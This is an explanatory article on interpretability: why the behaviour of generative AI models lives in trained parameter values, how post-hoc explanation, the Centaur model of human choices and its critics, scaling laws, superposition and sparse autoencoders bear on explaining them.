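# Why learned parameter values make generative AI systems hard to explain, and how far explanation after training can go

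## What does it mean to say that a system's behaviour lives in its parameter values?

A generative AI system is a program that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The most widely used are large language models, which produce text and drive chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Programmers write only a small part of such a system by hand, a fairly short set of equations. Training, a long computation over an enormous body of examples, then sets the billions or even trillions of numbers in those equations. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and almost everything the system can do depends on their values.

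The equations of many generative AI systems are public, and for some of them the parameter values are too. Even so, nobody can in general say why a large language model gave one answer and not another. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that people who use a model for high-stakes work such as fact-checking care how it arrived at its answer, because they have to decide whether to rely on it. Research on this problem is called "explainable AI" or "interpretability", and much of the difficulty comes from the parameters.

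### How a language model turns numbers into text

IBM's Granite 4.1, for example, has a fairly conventional design and 30 billion parameters. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives its dimensions. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 100,352 entries. For each entry, the model stores a vector, or row of numbers, made up of 4,096 parameters, and it replaces each token in the text with the matching vector. The table of vectors contains about 411 million parameters, and all further processing comes after this lookup.

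The vectors then pass through 64 layers, one after another. Elhage and colleagues (2021), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describe the standard arrangement, the transformer. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (the latter also goes by "MLP", for multilayer perceptron). Each part reads the vector at a position in the text, computes something from it, and adds the result back on. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to a vector x:

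x → x + attention(x), and then x → x + MLP(x)

The vector at each position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as the token's row from the table, and every layer adds to it.

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads, with 32 in each layer of Granite. For the current token, each head computes how much to draw from each token so far, then blends their information in those proportions. If the text runs "The keys were on the table, so Maria picked", a head might draw mostly from "keys", which would help the model continue with "them".

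The feed-forward part processes one position at a time and consists of neurons, with thousands in each layer. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies each number in the vector by a separate parameter, adds up the products, and passes the total through a function that keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A second set of parameters determines what the neuron adds to the running sum. The first set, taken across all the neurons in a layer, forms a rectangular grid called a weight matrix, with one row for each neuron. The computer multiplies the vector by this matrix to calculate all the neurons' totals together.

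An activation is any number that the network computes while processing an input, such as a neuron's output. Activations change with every token, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the vector into a score for each of the 100,352 tokens, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

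Where do the parameter values come from? According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have no idea how to choose good ones in advance, so they start with random ones. They give the network a snippet of real text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. If p was 0.1 the error is about 2.3, and if p was 0.5 it is about 0.7. For each parameter θ, the training program works out how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly, and it moves the parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

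θ → θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of predictions, without a person ever deciding what any given parameter is for.

### The equation and the numbers that fill it

In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, Rosenbloom (2025) divides a system into two parts, which helps separate what people design from what training supplies. He calls the fixed structures and processes "architecture", and whatever else the system needs to behave effectively "variable content". Variable content can also include knowledge people write by hand, but in a neural network nearly all of it is the parameter values that training produces.

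Rosenbloom illustrates this with Newton's law of gravitation, F = G(m₁ × m₂)/r². The equation is the architecture, and the two masses, the distance and possibly the constant G are the variable content. Even without those values, a reader can see from the equation that larger masses and shorter distances mean a stronger force. A reader can learn much less from a neural architecture alone. Rosenbloom remarks that an architecture without its content typically has little or no substantive behaviour to compare with anything, and a transformer with random parameters produces gibberish.

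Another difference matters more for explanation. The quantities in Newton's law have meanings before anyone fills in their values. For example, m₁ is the mass of a particular body, which a physicist can measure without using the law. A parameter in a weight matrix is initially defined only by its position in the matrix, and it acquires whatever role it plays during training.

The behaviour of even a very small network can depend heavily on the value of one parameter. Consider a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds a threshold b, and otherwise outputs 0.

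| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | Output when b = 1.5 | Output when b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With b = 1.5 the unit computes AND, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With b = 0.5 it computes OR, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The equation is the same in both cases, so a reader who knew only the equation could not tell which function the unit computes.

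The size of a change in the parameter is a poor guide to its effect. Moving b from 1.9 to 1.1 doesn't change the unit's behaviour, while moving it from 1.1 to 0.9 turns AND into OR. The architecture also limits what changing b can do. No value of b makes the unit output 1 when and only when exactly one input is 1, because a sum of 2 exceeds any threshold that a sum of 1 exceeds.

Developers of full-sized models also deliberately make new systems by keeping existing equations and changing the parameter values. Raschka lists a German-English model whose developers used the unmodified architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and trained it from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens that they chose themselves. Cisco kept the design of an IBM Granite model and trained the model further to locate security flaws in software.

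A system's behaviour lives in its parameter values in the sense that changing the values, while keeping the architecture fixed, changes the behaviour. It does not follow that each behaviour is located in particular parameters, such as some for German grammar or for arithmetic, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Why reading every number is not enough

The models Raschka lists from April to November 2026 have between 350 million and 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest are Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and two later models that developers made by training it further. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company put all of Kimi K3's parameters online in July for anyone to download. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years.

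Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. In 92 of its 93 layers, the feed-forward part consists largely of 896 separate blocks, or "experts", and a routing step selects 16 of them for each token. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the number of parameters used for any one token as 104 billion. It also describes a later stage of training by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well, so the goal of the adjustments changes during training. Kimi K3's layers also retrieve earlier results selectively, whereas a standard transformer adds them all up.

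A researcher who has a model's files can look up any parameter and record any activation. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but notes that the numbers are still not an explanation. Researchers can also change a parameter or an activation and see how the output changes, far more precisely than a neuroscientist can do the same in a brain. The results can be hard to interpret. Even when there is strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by changing a different part.

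Someone can know every number in a system exactly and still be unable to explain what the system does. Anyone with enough hardware can find out what Kimi K3 will do with a given prompt by running it (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, recommends 64 or more specialised processors). The run always gives the right probabilities but no reason for them, and the next prompt requires another run. An explanation should be shorter than the computation it explains, or at least easier to follow, and it should carry over from one case to another.

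In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the parameters to a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions, and the architecture to the computer that executes them. The whole program is in the file, but it is illegible when opened in a text editor. Engineers can often work backwards from the instructions to something like the source code, the readable text that a programmer wrote.

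A neural network is less certain to yield to being taken apart than an ordinary program. Olah explains in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that training turns an objective directly into parameters, without ever producing anything like source code. Researchers therefore have to hope that a readable version of the network can be written, whereas engineers working on an ordinary program know that one once existed. Whether a network's parts separate cleanly enough for this is disputed.

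### What would count as an explanation

Some systems come with explanations built in. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, applied rules that people had written, and it could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. The list explained the diagnosis because the rules had produced it. Large language models have no such list. Explanations of them are mostly post-hoc, meaning that someone produces them after training, for a model that was not built to supply them. Sun notes that post-hoc methods that highlight the important words in an input have a practical advantage, since they require no change to the model and no retraining.

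An explanation may also cover a single output or the whole system. Sun's running example is a fact-checking model judging a claim that places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA. A highlight explanation of its verdict might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA" as the words that mattered most. This covers only that verdict and doesn't show how the model treats other claims.

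Explaining one output of a threshold unit is different from explaining the whole unit. When both inputs are 1, an AND unit and an OR unit both output 1, so an observer can't tell from that output which unit produced it. "It computes OR" explains the whole unit, covering all four combinations of inputs.

Now suppose the unit is the OR unit, and someone explains its output by saying "it gave 1 because both inputs were 1". This explanation is wrong, because either input alone would have been enough, but it sounds reasonable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and this one is plausible but not faithful.

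Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision. Developers have trained this component to imitate example explanations, which rewards text that resembles a good explanation. Nothing in the training ties the text to what produced the decision, so the result is likely to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. They think it is dangerous to confuse the two properties. An unconvincing explanation at least puts people on their guard, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

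Sun adds a third property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve their goal. Plausibility and utility are easier to study than faithfulness, because researchers can ask people or watch them work. Researchers can record every activation, but the recording doesn't show which activations amount to the reason for an answer. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Sun warns that conclusions from these tests can vary with the task and the model.

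One such test is whether someone who understands an explanation of how a system works can predict what the system will do with an input they have not yet seen. If the explanation is right, they should be able to. For the threshold unit, someone who says "both inputs were 1" and takes that to be required will expect an output of 0 when only one input is 1. The OR unit outputs 1, so the explanation fails. Sun reports that researchers have run this test with language models, measuring whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

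Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Someone who has watched a system long enough may predict it well from habit, without knowing how it works. A second copy of the parameters would predict every output perfectly, but nobody would call the copy an explanation. Rosenbloom says that accuracy is usually the first thing people ask of a theory, but far from the only thing. Rosenbloom also asks for lawfulness, the degree to which a theory is coherent and stated in general principles.

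## Why are learned parameter values said to lack general principles?

Newton's law of gravitation describes the attraction between any two bodies in one equation. Nobody has a comparable equation for what the parameters of Granite or Kimi K3 do, and Rosenbloom argues that nothing in the training of such systems aims to produce one. He bases this on a comparison of generative systems with cognitive architectures, programs such as Soar and ACT-R whose builders intend them to model a whole mind. These programs hold much of their knowledge in symbols, for example in the rule "if the light is red, wait". Rosenbloom helped to build Soar and is hardly neutral, but his comparison does not favor cognitive architectures on every point.

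### The argument, premise by premise

Rosenbloom's criterion of lawfulness, which requires coherence and general principles, concerns only the form of a theory. An inverse-cube law of gravity, F = G(m₁ × m₂)/r³, would be false but just as lawful as Newton's law.

1. A theory is more lawful the more coherent it is, and the more it consists of general propositions.
2. A generative architecture is a small set of general equations, so it is highly lawful, often more so than a cognitive architecture that exists mainly as a body of code.
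3. Training selects parameter values by how well they meet its learning criterion. If the values turn out coherent or principled, that is a side effect.
4. Symbols are a better basis for lawfulness than masses of parameter values, especially where people have written the content by hand.

The ranking therefore reverses. Generative architectures beat cognitive architectures on lawfulness, but once the content is in place, cognitive systems beat generative ones.

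A transformer's equations are so general that they reveal almost nothing about what a particular system does, since the same equations can run a chatbot or a detector of security flaws. An architecture can be described by general laws partly because nearly everything that determines a system's specific behavior is in the parameters.

A general principle of the kind Rosenbloom wants would be about German, arithmetic, or whatever else the network deals with, and no single parameter amounts to a claim about any of those. "The number in row 12, column 40 is 0.031" is a proposition, and the network may use that number on every token of every text, but the proposition is only about the network.

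The premise about side effects is true, but it means only that training does not aim at principles. Training can still produce them, as when small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, learned a method that researchers can write down as trigonometry. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens, and Rosenbloom's comparison, which is openly qualitative, contains none.

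### Very large collections of rules

Rosenbloom concedes that symbols do not guarantee lawfulness. A program could consist of a million readable rules and still contain no general principle, if each rule only gave the answer to one particular question.

The comparison is also between small symbolic systems and enormous numerical ones, so part of the symbolic systems' advantage may come from their size. By Rosenbloom's own account, most cognitive systems cover only a limited range of tasks because they contain so little knowledge. Larger symbolic systems do exist, and Rosenbloom cites work from 1993 on matching 100,000 learned rules. At a minute per rule, a person reading nonstop could finish them in about 70 days. This would show what each rule does when it applies, but not what happens when several hundred apply in succession.

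Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the best-known attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and it grew to millions of statements. Its content is far more principled than a weight matrix, since a reader can find a general statement about containers, for example, and ask whether it is true. Its advantage in coherence is much smaller, because its engineers divided the statements into "microtheories", each meant to be consistent internally but free to contradict the others.

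Rosenbloom's later essay, *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026), puts rules and networks even closer together. It places AI technologies on a map with three yes-or-no dimensions. Soar's rules and feedforward neural networks differ on only one, which is whether the system works on symbols or on numbers attached to symbols. Soar's rules and planning differ on two, though both are traditional symbolic methods. If the map is right, the advantage of rules over networks has to come from that single difference, not from rules being "cognitive" and networks "neural".

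### Could compression produce principles?

The training objective gives the most promising reason to expect general principles in the learned values. The error on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This also measures how briefly the token can be encoded. If a sender and a receiver both have the model, the sender can transmit the token in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. Training that lowers the error therefore shortens the encoded text, and short encodings tend to come from general rules. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but the method children learn for adding them fits on a card. A network without room for the table has to learn something more like the method.

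Rosenbloom leaves this question open. One criterion in the comparison is minimality, the size of a theory, and Rosenbloom concludes that nobody can rank the two kinds of system on it without knowing how much compression training achieves compared with general symbolic structures. Rosenbloom also holds that if two theories cover the same phenomena, the smaller one must consist of more general parts. Together, these claims imply that a network that compresses its data strongly must have general parts, which is half of what it takes to be principled.

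Even if a network's parameters compressed its training text well, they would not necessarily be understandable. A compressed file is shorter than the original but much harder to read, because compression reuses pieces whether or not they correspond to anything a person could state. The basic error measure also doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has, so training favours short encodings of the text more strongly than it favours a small theory. Some of what a language model has to predict, such as a stranger's date of birth, follows no rule and cannot be compressed.

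### Lawlessness and hallucination

Language models often go wrong on those incompressible facts, producing fluent but false statements that researchers call hallucinations. Rosenbloom says that a lack of lawfulness is likely to contribute significantly to them. The same paper also gives a different explanation, that generative systems are trained to predict the next word, so their accuracy suffers when people use them for anything broader. Habaraduwa (2024) similarly argues in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* that optimising for plausible language should produce hallucinations. An objective that rewards plausible text would produce them whether or not the resulting parameters were lawful, so this second explanation makes the first less necessary.

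*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation of false answers that doesn't depend on whether parameter values follow general principles. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the analysis implies that a model which has just been trained to predict that text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it has too little evidence to tell the right date from other plausible dates. Later training fails to stop the guessing because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance.

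Their account also supplies a counterexample to the link between hallucination and lawlessness. A program with a fixed table of questions and answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, even though a table of particular facts contains almost no general principles. Conversely, a program whose only rule for the English past tense was "add -ed" would be completely lawful but would confidently produce "goed". The table program avoids hallucination because there is a sharp boundary between what the table contains and what it doesn't.

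Lawful content might still help in practice, for instance by making the limits of a system's knowledge easier to see. To support the stronger claim, someone would have to show that, among networks trained on the same text, those with more principled content hallucinate less. Rosenbloom offers no such comparison. For now, the statistical account is better supported.

### Centaur, a predictor of human choices

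Rosenbloom repeatedly uses Centaur, a generative system, as an example. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a single model that could predict what people do in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. Centaur is a good test of the argument because it is supposed to be a step towards a theory, and psychology already has small, principled theories to compare it with.

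The researchers first wrote out 160 experiments as text, in a collection named Psych-101 that contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. A typical transcript gives the instructions for choosing between two slot machines, B and C, then lists each key press and the points it won. The researchers then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the key presses.

This extra training did not change Llama's 70 billion parameters. Beside each large weight matrix W, the researchers added two thin matrices, A and B, and the network used W + BA in place of W. For example, an 8,000-by-8,000 W contains 64 million numbers, while an 8,000-by-8 B and an 8-by-8,000 A together contain only 128,000. In total, the added matrices had 0.15% as many parameters as the original model. The training program counted errors only on the tokens that recorded a human response.

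Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average error per choice for this group was 0.44, against 0.58 for unmodified Llama and 0.56 for a collection of specialised psychological models. Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in every experiment but one.

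The researchers also tested Centaur on situations absent from the training data. One experiment in Psych-101 involves spaceships travelling to planets, and Centaur predicted well when another study recast the same task as a story about magic carpets (an error of 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model). It also predicted well in a task with three slot machines, although the closest training experiments had only two. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, its error was 1.65, down from Llama's 1.92. These questions normally have five possible answers, so blind guessing would give an error of about 1.61. By this measure, Centaur improved on Llama but did no better than guessing.

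Rosenbloom credits Centaur with combining breadth and accuracy, which its builders achieved by starting from a rough model of nearly everything and refining it. But Rosenbloom finds that it falls short on lawfulness and on clarity, meaning that it has no single plain interpretation. For example, Centaur can give the probability that people will try an unfamiliar slot machine, but all it provides to explain why they do is some 70 billion parameter values.

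### What the critics found

Psychologists have made the same complaint more bluntly. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the Psych-101 dataset but argue that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it, and that explanation is psychology's main aim. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that it proposes no mechanisms and that the same method would probably work on any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's supporters assume that producing the same outputs as people is evidence of having a similar mind, when a system with no cognition could produce those outputs.

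Bowers and colleagues also report that simple changes to an experiment make Centaur behave in ways no human would. O'Grady (2025) describes it recalling far too many digits and responding with superhuman reaction times. A copy of that news story on the site Kritik Bakis gives the figure as up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. Such failures are to be expected from a model that has learned content without principles. Any psychological theory of short-term memory would include a limit. Centaur's training data included people forgetting digits, but the model evidently did not learn from this a general limit that held elsewhere.

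Other critics doubt that Centaur even uses the experimental tasks. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could still outperform specialised models when they removed the task and left only the record of past choices. People repeat and alternate their choices in predictable ways, and much of Centaur's advantage came from these patterns.

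Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on three variants of the four tasks on which it was strongest. One variant removed the instructions, another removed everything except the choices, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions.

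The order to press J is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and in the transcript after the order, the participant regularly pressed something else. Predicting well would therefore mean treating this person as someone who was ignoring the order. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did best with the original text in every comparison, so the instructions made some difference.

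Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut idea in more detail. They trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101, the same data used for Centaur, by a very similar method. They then kept the layout of each transcript but replaced the details of what participants saw and what results they got with generic placeholders. This removed about three quarters of what the models had learned and left them predicting worse than chance. Shuffling the order of the trials worsened predictions in a task where earlier responses determined what came next, but not in one where the trials were independent. Past choices alone therefore cannot explain how these models succeed, though this is only indirect evidence about Centaur.

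Oh and Gobet agree with the critics on the larger point. They say that such models specify no mechanism and are not theories of cognition. They propose using the models to measure how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much a real theory still has to explain.

Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a proposed description of the participants' strategy, in which people count the positive ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. As a formal model, this scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the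 simple model had missed, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies brought the score to 71.7.

In this one small experiment, a one-sentence rule matched Centaur, a model with 70 billion parameters. That answers the charge that Centaur cannot contribute to theory. It also supports Rosenbloom's view, because the rule states the principle, and people found it by comparing Centaur's predictions with those of a readable model, not by reading Centaur's parameters.

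### A principled design filled with learned numbers

Two of Centaur's creators have since built a system that splits almost exactly along Rosenbloom's line between architecture and content. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, started from established ideas in psychology, such as that people learn from prediction errors and that forgetting depends on context. Their model, CORE, has six layers of memory. At each step a layer updates its memory in this way:

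new memory = α × old memory + β × (input − what the faded old memory predicted) × key

The key is a label under which the layer stores the new item, α sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and β is the learning rate. Unlike the parts of a transformer, every term has a psychological meaning before training begins.

CORE has 452,608 parameters. Binz and Schulz trained it on about 7 million choices from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101 that *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced. Its error was about 0.44 per choice on people held back for testing, against 0.65 for Centaur, and it predicted better in 47 of 62 studies. This comparison favors CORE because it was trained on other participants from those same studies, while Centaur was trained only on Psych-101. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a transformer of matching size on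 the same data as CORE. The transformer's error was 0.55, and CORE predicted better in all 62 studies. The two models also split words up differently, but when the researchers gave CORE the transformer's method, its advantage shrank only slightly.

The sizes also affect how much each model had to compress the data. Centaur's extra training added roughly ten new parameters for every human choice in Psych-101, so those parameters did not have to summarise the choices. CORE had to fit about fifteen choices per parameter. When run as a simulated participant, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies. It did worst on language and social judgment, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory.

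Training also gave CORE some regularities that nobody had written in. According to theories of ideal learning, people should adjust less to each new result as evidence accumulates, and CORE's learning rates did fall over the course of a game in 89 of the 128 components of the layer that the researchers examined. Its memory also became shorter-lived at the boundary between games in 94 of the 128, much as a theory of how people divide experience into events would predict. Rosenbloom allows for lawful content of this kind as a side effect of optimisation. The regularities are only partial, since about 30% of the components did not follow the pattern, and the researchers could recognise them only because they knew from the design which numbers were learning rates.

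The rest remains opaque because CORE computes α and β from the current input with a weight matrix. The equation shows that forgetting depends on context, but the learned numbers in the matrix determine how much forgetting each context causes. Binz and Schulz write that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". The better architecture expresses some of the principles in equations instead of parameters, but it does not make the remaining parameters readable.

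### Piantadosi's view that the parameters are the theory

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi rejects the assumption behind all these complaints and treats language models as serious theories of language in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). Habaraduwa summarizes this position as the claim that a model's learned parameters are themselves scientific theories.

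The case for treating learned parameters as a theory is stronger than psychologists' irritation with Centaur might suggest. Rosenbloom's later essay defines a theory as something that is about something, and treats accuracy and lawfulness as desirable but optional. By that definition, Llama's parameters could count as a theory of English, though not a lawful one. Unlike many verbal theories, they also give a definite probability for every possible next word, so anyone can check them against new text and find them wrong.

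Habaraduwa argues that a trained model is another phenomenon that needs explaining, rather than an explanation of one. The argument uses a test from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that attributes winter to the goddess Demeter's grief fails this test because any other aggrieved god could take her place. Many parameters seem to fail it too. For example, the threshold unit that computes AND gives the same outputs whether b is 1.1 or 1.9.

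The same essay gives a more instructive example from history. In 1801 astronomers lost sight of the asteroid Ceres after 22 observations, and Gauss worked out where it would reappear by fitting six numbers to the data. Habaraduwa treats Gauss's work as prediction and Kepler's laws as explanation. But Gauss's equation came from Kepler's laws, so each of the six numbers, such as the tilt of the orbit, had a meaning before he fitted it, like the masses in Newton's law. A transformer's parameters have no such meaning before training, which is a more exact objection to Piantadosi than the general complaint that the numbers come from data.

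Some of this dispute is about the word "theory" and hardly worth settling. The important question is whether having Llama's parameters helps anyone understand English better. The parameters alone do not, because, as Habaraduwa argues, somebody still has to find out what is in them.

### Scaling laws

Neural networks do follow some general quantitative principles, and it would be odd to call the field lawless without mentioning them. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describe the average error L of a language model with N parameters after training on D tokens by a formula of this form:

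L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and the data became. The researchers estimate all five constants from many training runs. (α and β here are unrelated to CORE's.) Increasing N or D lowers the error by predictable, diminishing amounts. The formula is coherent, propositional and general, so it easily meets Rosenbloom's standard.

However, the formula describes training, and the only properties of a model it includes are N and D. It has no term for anything a particular network has learned. Two networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting values therefore get the same predicted error, even if one gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives Sydney.

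Oh and Gobet's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data for their largest model, its error fell by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008, which suggests that another doubling would bring little. The effect of model size depended on the test. The scores of eight models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, differed by at most 0.028 on new participants in experiments from the training data, but by up to 0.244 on experiments outside it. These results help in deciding how large a model to train, but they don't show whether the models used what the participants saw. To find that out, the researchers had to blank out that information and see how the results changed.

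## Are the parts of a trained network tangled or readable?

To read a network's parameters the way an engineer reads a compiled program, a researcher needs parts that make sense one at a time. The neuron is the obvious candidate because it always adds the same fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running sum. By 2023 many researchers had given up on single neurons, but in 2026 several groups argued that they had done so too early.

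### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so someone who knows only that it is active can't tell which of the four the model is processing. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

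The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is some property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean", and its direction is the pattern of activations that goes with it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks store features this way.

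Three features in a plane are enough to see how it works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the network multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. For two directions of length 1, the result is the cosine of the angle between them. If only the first feature is on, the network stores (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, because cos 120° = −0.5. A function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the original feature values.

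The scheme is less accurate when two features are on together. The vectors for the first and second add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are on, the vectors cancel and the network stores nothing. The scheme is therefore worthwhile only for sparse features, which are usually off. If each is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is on about 13.5% of the time, and two or more are on about 0.7% of the time.

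Suppose the two coordinates are the activations of two neurons. The first neuron's values for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second's are 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Neither neuron represents a single feature, even though the network can recover each feature perfectly when it occurs alone.

Elhage and colleagues did not build such arrangements by hand. They trained networks to squeeze five features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover them:

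x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When the features were always on, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was off 80% of the time, the network stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring features were then 72 degrees apart and interfered by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. ReLU doesn't remove positive interference, so the network also learned a slightly negative bias b that cancelled it. Networks without ReLU never stored more than two features.

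Interference is severe in a plane but much milder in a large model. In the 4,096 dimensions of Granite's residual stream, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the space can hold far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions.

None of this shows that superposition makes the neurons of a large model polysemantic. The article *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two ideas because researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. For example, two perpendicular features turned 45 degrees away from two neurons will each activate both neurons, even though the features do not overlap.

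In an example from Bricken and colleagues, training would favour a polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible. A network with a single neuron, which is either on or off, must predict the next token in four equally likely situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network predicts perfectly there but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average error of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the average error falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

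### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, a researcher can try to recover their directions from the activations. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large list. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They recorded the 512 activations, x, at 8 billion positions in text. The autoencoder's first half converts each x into a much longer list of feature activations, 4,096 of them in the version they studied most:

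f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The second half tries to rebuild the original from the list:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Each d is a direction of length 1. Training sets W, b, c and all the directions so as to reduce this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆)

The first term grows when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second grows with the total feature activation, so most of the f's end up at zero, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, there would be countless ways to write 512 numbers as a sum of 4,096 directions, and no reason to expect the training program to find a meaningful one.

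One of the resulting features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron matched the feature, and 27 neurons contributed appreciably to its direction.

To compare features with neurons generally, one of the researchers scored samples of both on a scale up to 14 without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it was for. In another 2023 project, at OpenAI, researchers found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who had started the project.

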